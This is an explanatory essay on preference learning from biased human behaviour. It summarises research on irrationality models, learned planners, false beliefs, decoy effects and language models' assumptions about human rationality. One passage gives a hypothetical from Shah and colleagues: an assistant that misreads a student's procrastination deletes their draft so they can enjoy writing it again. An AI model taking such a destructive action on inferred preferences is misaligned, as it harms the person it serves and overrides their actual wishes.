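Perfect behaviour can hide preferences that a bias would expose. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied this by changing parts of the equation that a perfect planner uses to value a situation:

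V(now) = the highest average, over the available actions, of reward + γ × V(next).

A simulated person can be made optimistic by having them overestimate the chances of good outcomes, or short-sighted by having them plan only a few steps ahead. Chan and colleagues simulated such people in small random worlds, then used a learner that knew each person's bias to infer their rewards. For every type of bias except one based on prospect theory, some strength of the bias made behaviour more informative about rewards than perfectly rational choices were. Extreme biases usually made it less informative.

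They also simulated drivers joining a lane of traffic. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars, however much they cared about speed. Short-sighted drivers did the same unless they cared a great deal about speed, in which case they left the road to overtake. The learner considered four possible reward functions, so a blind guess would give the true one a probability of 25 percent:

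| How far ahead the driver plans | Typical probability the learner gives the true reward function |
|---|---|
| 7 steps | 25% |
| 5 steps | 44% |
| 3 steps | 50% |

The learner benefits only if it models the bias. When it assumed noisy rationality instead, it often did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour. For example, a learner might start with a 50 percent probability that the person who went to donut shops twice and the café once prefers the café. If it assumes noisy rationality, with a β × d of 1, those three visits will lower the probability to 27 percent. If the person does prefer the café, the visits will have made the learner's estimate less accurate.

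A rough model of the bias was often enough to beat assuming noisy rationality. The learner could assume the right type of bias but the wrong strength, or even confuse two kinds of short-sightedness, and still do better. Chan and colleagues used simulations because nobody can check an inference against a real person's reward function. They suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate tasks to robots.

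So a strong assumption about human error can help a learner more than a weak one if it is nearly true, but it can do harm if it is wrong. Shah and colleagues point out that a learner that explained the graduate student's behaviour by hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. An assistant that believed this could delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

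### Calibrating on known goals

Shah and colleagues tried to avoid choosing a bias in advance by learning the whole planner from data. Armstrong and Mindermann's Theorem 1 rules this out without further assumptions, so they assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also needed a starting point. One method gave the learner the person's preferences in some of the tasks, and the other assumed that people are close to optimal.

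If the learner knows the reward functions for some tasks, it can split p(R) = π into two easier problems. It can first infer the planner p from the reward function R and policy π of each of those tasks. It can then use that planner and the policy from another task to infer that task's unknown reward function. Shah and colleagues used a neural network as the planner because they could adjust it gradually to fit almost any way of planning.

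They simulated 12 kinds of people walking around grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some were impatient, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident, and half of them also chose noisily. The learner with known goals saw 7,000 policies with their rewards, and had to infer the rewards behind another 1,000. The other learner first practised on simulated perfect planners, then adjusted its planner and the rewards together. Shah and colleagues scored each method by how much true reward a perfect planner would collect if it acted on the inferred rewards:

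| What the learner did | Share of the best possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect choice | 67.0% |
| Assumed noisy rationality | 79.7% |
| Learned the planner from known goals | 89.5% |
| Learned the planner, starting near perfect choice | 86.4% |
| Learned the planner with no starting point | 2.6% |

The last row is what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann. The learner with no starting point inferred almost worthless rewards, yet it predicted behaviour better than any other method. When the simulated person was a perfect planner, it correctly predicted 72 percent of their moves in new grids, compared with 62 percent for the learner with known goals.

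The neural network also planned poorly. When people chose without noise, an exact planner that assumed nearly perfect choice collected 88 to 99 percent of the possible reward, and it beat both learned planners even when the people were biased. But with some of the noisy people, the exact planner collected only 9 percent. Shah and colleagues conclude that learners will need both data and built-in knowledge about human biases until such networks plan better.

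Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, learn only a person's false beliefs about how the world works, and assume that the person acts almost perfectly given those beliefs. Twelve participants played a video game in which they had to land a spacecraft at one of nine sites. The researchers knew the goal each time, so they could look for the laws of physics under which the players' choices would have been nearly right. They found the physics of a slower game than the real one, which fits the players' tendency to fall too fast and crash.

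The computer then used this false physics to help. Each time a player pressed a key, it calculated where the player expected the craft to go and fired whichever thrusters would take it there. Players landed successfully more often and crashed less. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how well their intended actions were carried out at an average of 5.25 with help and 2.75 without. This is good evidence that the learner had found something true about the players' beliefs. Reddy and colleagues also found that learning such beliefs helps to infer unknown rewards, but they tested this only in simulation.

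The learner needs several known goals. If it sees only one landing site, it can explain everything by supposing that the player thinks every button leads there. With nine sites, it has to find one set of beliefs that explains nine different flights. In the simulation, inferring beliefs and rewards together, with no known goals, beat random guessing but did much worse than learning the beliefs first.

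A learner could treat the walker the same way. If we sent them out for coffee a few times and saw which closed cafés they tried, we could discover that they rely on last year's opening hours. We would then have reason to interpret their next walk to a closed café as a search for coffee. This still requires the normative assumption that the walker was trying to get coffee on those errands.

### Easy decisions as a source of known goals

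Researchers can assign people goals in a video game, but in everyday life a learner has to work out what those goals are. It could use the easy-decision rule to infer what someone wants from their easy decisions. Those decisions contain too few mistakes to reveal the person's biases, so the learner would then have to look at hard decisions in which that same goal is the only one at stake.

Suppose somebody nearly always takes the cheaper of two phone plans when one plainly dominates the other. The learner infers that they want to pay less. It then watches them choose between plans with identical service but complicated charges. Both times the difference is $10 a month, and the person finds the cheaper plan 95 percent of the time when the comparison is easy but only 60 percent when it is hard. Under noisy rationality, β per dollar is

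ln(0.95 / 0.05) / 10 = 0.29 for easy comparisons, and ln(0.60 / 0.40) / 10 = 0.04 for hard ones.

Now the person chooses between two plans whose complicated charges add up to the same total, and picks the one with better customer service 70 percent of the time. To find what the service is worth to them, we divide ln(0.70 / 0.30), or 0.85, by β. The β from easy comparisons gives about $3 a month, and the β from hard ones gives about $21. A learner calibrated only on easy decisions would underestimate the value of the service, because it would treat choices made in confusion as evidence that the person cares little about it.

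Calibration can also reveal the direction of a mistake. If the person keeps choosing the plan with the lower fixed fee, even when it costs more overall, the learner can conclude that they overlook the data charges. If they later make a similar choice when their goal is unknown, the learner then has no reason to infer that they like low fees.

For this to work, the person has to care about money in the same way in the hard decisions as in the easy ones. They also have to make the same kinds of mistakes whether or not we know their goal. Shah and colleagues call their version of this assumption strong, because people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. It seems reasonable to assume that biases carry over from choosing one phone plan to choosing another, and perhaps to choosing health insurance. But for some of the hardest decisions, such as choosing a career or designing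 a city, there may be no similar task in which we already know what people want.

### Models from cognitive science

A learner could borrow a theory of how people reach a decision instead of assembling biases one by one. *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) builds on Howes and colleagues' account of why decoys affect people's choices. In the paper's model, someone choosing between hotels estimates how good each one is overall, with random errors. They also notice simple facts, such as which hotel is cheaper and which has better reviews, though they occasionally get these wrong too. They combine their estimates with these facts and choose the hotel that seems best on average.

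A learner observes the choice but not what the person noticed, so it would have to average over every impression the person might have had. The exact average takes too long to calculate, so De Peuter and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate it.

The new model predicted human choices better than the Bradley–Terry model on all four datasets, which covered hotels, cars, rented property and voting districts, but it improved the standard measure of fit by only 1 to 6.5 percent. The preferences it inferred improved much more. For the voting districts, people had chosen which ones looked most compact, and small groups had separately ranked whole sets of districts. The Bradley–Terry model's inferred ranking agreed with the groups' rankings on the order of about 58 percent of pairs, and the new model's agreed on about 81 percent. A small gain in prediction can therefore accompany a large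 improvement in the inferred preferences, which is another reason not to judge preference learners by predictive accuracy alone.

The researchers built prior knowledge about plausible errors into the new model for this test, which may explain part of that gain. Compactness is also a judgement about shape, so the result doesn't show how well the model would recover what people want from a job or a holiday. On the car data, an older statistical model that lets the importance of each feature vary with the menu did better. De Peuter and colleagues suspect they had too few different menus to train on. Combining the two models gave the best or equal best results on the other three collections.

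The model's normative assumption is that each person has a stable utility function and that menus affect only how well they estimate it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes assumptions of this kind, arguing that people construct their preferences and may hold values that have no common scale. If a decoy changes what somebody wants, a learner using this model will correct a mistake the person didn't make. De Peuter and colleagues note that the model leaves out reading and interpreting, which are a large part of an annotator's work when comparing chatbot answers.

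People can make other mistakes in longer tasks. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes simulated people who think a few steps ahead, act, and then think again. They can fail to plan far enough ahead, slip while carrying out a plan, or briefly confuse their goal with a similar one. In one example, a simulated person in a maze wants a red gem behind two locked doors. Each key works only once, and the person gets stuck after using one on the first door without collecting the others they need.

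Human observers and the model both identified the red gem as the goal as soon as the first door opened, although the observers could see that the figure would never reach it. A learner that assumed noisy rationality shifted its guess towards the yellow gem, because that was the only one the figure could still reach without a key. In another experiment in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, a figure trying to spell "pear" with blocks produced "paer". People and the model recognised the misspelling, while the noisy-rationality learner favoured "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

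Across all the stories, the model's inferences correlated with people's at 0.87 in the maze and 0.86 with the blocks. Noisy rationality did well when the mistakes were brief, since a short detour looks much like a random slip. The figures in the stories were simulated, so the researchers knew the right answers and could see that the observers were often right. But a model that matches human observers makes their assumptions too. It treats "pear" as the goal and "paer" as confusion, so it would misread someone who meant to spell "Paer" as a name.

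### Human judgement about mistakes

People can recognise a goal behind a mistake without being able to describe the mistake. When asked what had gone wrong in the last stories they saw, the participants in these experiments correctly identified slips only 20 percent of the time. So we can't expect to learn people's normative assumptions just by asking for the rules they use. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* suggests that we can recognise goals in this way because our goals, our understanding of our own failings and our expectations of other people evolved together, which makes it easy to work out one from another. Armstrong thinks a machine would need something similar to tell goals from mistakes as we do.

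In Armstrong's poker story, Alice calls either because she wants money and expects to win or because she wants to please Bob and expects to lose, and only her inner workings would show which. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* writes her down as a short program, which estimates her chance of winning as

P(win) = a × (estimate from the cards) + (1 − a) × (estimate from Bob's manner).

Suppose the cards suggest a 95 percent chance of winning and Bob's confidence suggests 20 percent. Here are two versions of Alice, with invented weights:

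| Alice's goal | Weight on the cards (a) | P(win) | Rule | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 0.9 | 87.5% | Call if above 50% | Calls |
| Pleasing Bob | 0.1 | 27.5% | Call if below 50% | Calls |

The programs have opposite rules but make the same choice. A commenter on *Beyond algorithmic equivalence* expected differences of this kind to show up in behaviour once the inputs change, and in this case they would. With cards that suggest only a 10 percent chance of winning, the Alice who wants money folds and the other Alice still calls. The reply was that the difference is easy to detect because the programs are tidy, and that a few messy extra connections would make it much harder to detect. People may also lack a settled motive when they choose. A commenter on Armstrong's *Poker example* suggests that if Alice ends up with Bob, she will decide that Bob was what she wanted.

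Armstrong has proposed a simple normative assumption for agents whose programs we can read. The learner searches the program for a part that gives each history a number, and another part that uses those numbers to choose actions. If the agent does choose this way, the learner treats the numbers as the agent's rewards. A short rule like this can recover a reward function far more complicated than the rule. The learner would also have to check that the agent tries to raise the numbers, or it would mistake a cost function, which an agent tries to minimize, for a reward function.

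Armstrong accepts that the search would find nothing in a human brain. *Learning human preferences* distinguishes knowing how an agent's parts work from knowing what they mean, such as which part holds its beliefs. Because the parts of a brain are not labeled, an assumption that worked for people would have to contain a lot of knowledge about humans.

### Language models as a source of priors

Language models might supply some of that knowledge, because they learn from text in which people explain, excuse and criticise each other's choices. A learner could ask a model how likely a certain mistake is, or whether an action looks like a mistake. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested models in 2024 and found that they did much better on one of these questions than on the other.

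The researchers asked five models to predict which of two gambles people would choose, using 9,831 problems with known human answers. People's actual choices correlated at 0.48 with the rule of taking the higher average payoff. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with that rule, but at only 0.61 with what people did. When it was asked to predict monkeys' choices instead, it assumed less rationality, and its predictions came closer to the human choices. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' predictions were noisier, and GPT-4 Turbo's seemed at times to ignore the probabilities.

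The models were wrong about what people would do, whether people passed up the highest average payoff by mistake or because they disliked risk. A preference learner that took its planner from such a model would in effect assume too high a β, which Ghosal and colleagues found to be more harmful than assuming one that is too low.

The same models were much better at interpreting choices the way people do. Liu and colleagues gave them the 47 choices from Jern and colleagues' experiment and asked them to rank the choices by how strong a liking for a particular sweet each one suggested. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with the participants' ranking. When the options were electric shocks instead of sweets, the correlation was 0.87. The models seem to have learned people's tendency to assume that others choose rationally.

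Much stronger models have since replaced these, so the exact figures may be out of date. Within the study, greater ability alone didn't solve the problem. GPT-4o's predictions correlated more strongly with the highest average payoff (0.94) than those of the large (0.80) and small (0.57) versions of Llama 3, but GPT-4o was no better than the large Llama at predicting people. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave a wide range of models, including newer ones, experiments designed by psychologists and economists to reveal human biases. More advanced models gave more human-like answers about preferences, while advanced large models often gave rational answers about beliefs. The models gave their own answers rather than predicting people's, so the results don't show whether newer models expect people to be less rational.

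Training on real choices can help. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a language model trained on these gambles predicted people's choices about as well as specialised programs did. But the record of choices doesn't show which of them were mistakes and which expressed a dislike of risk. To decide that, a learner would still rely on the opinions in the model's training text, and people disagree about some of the best-known cases, including the Allais paradox.
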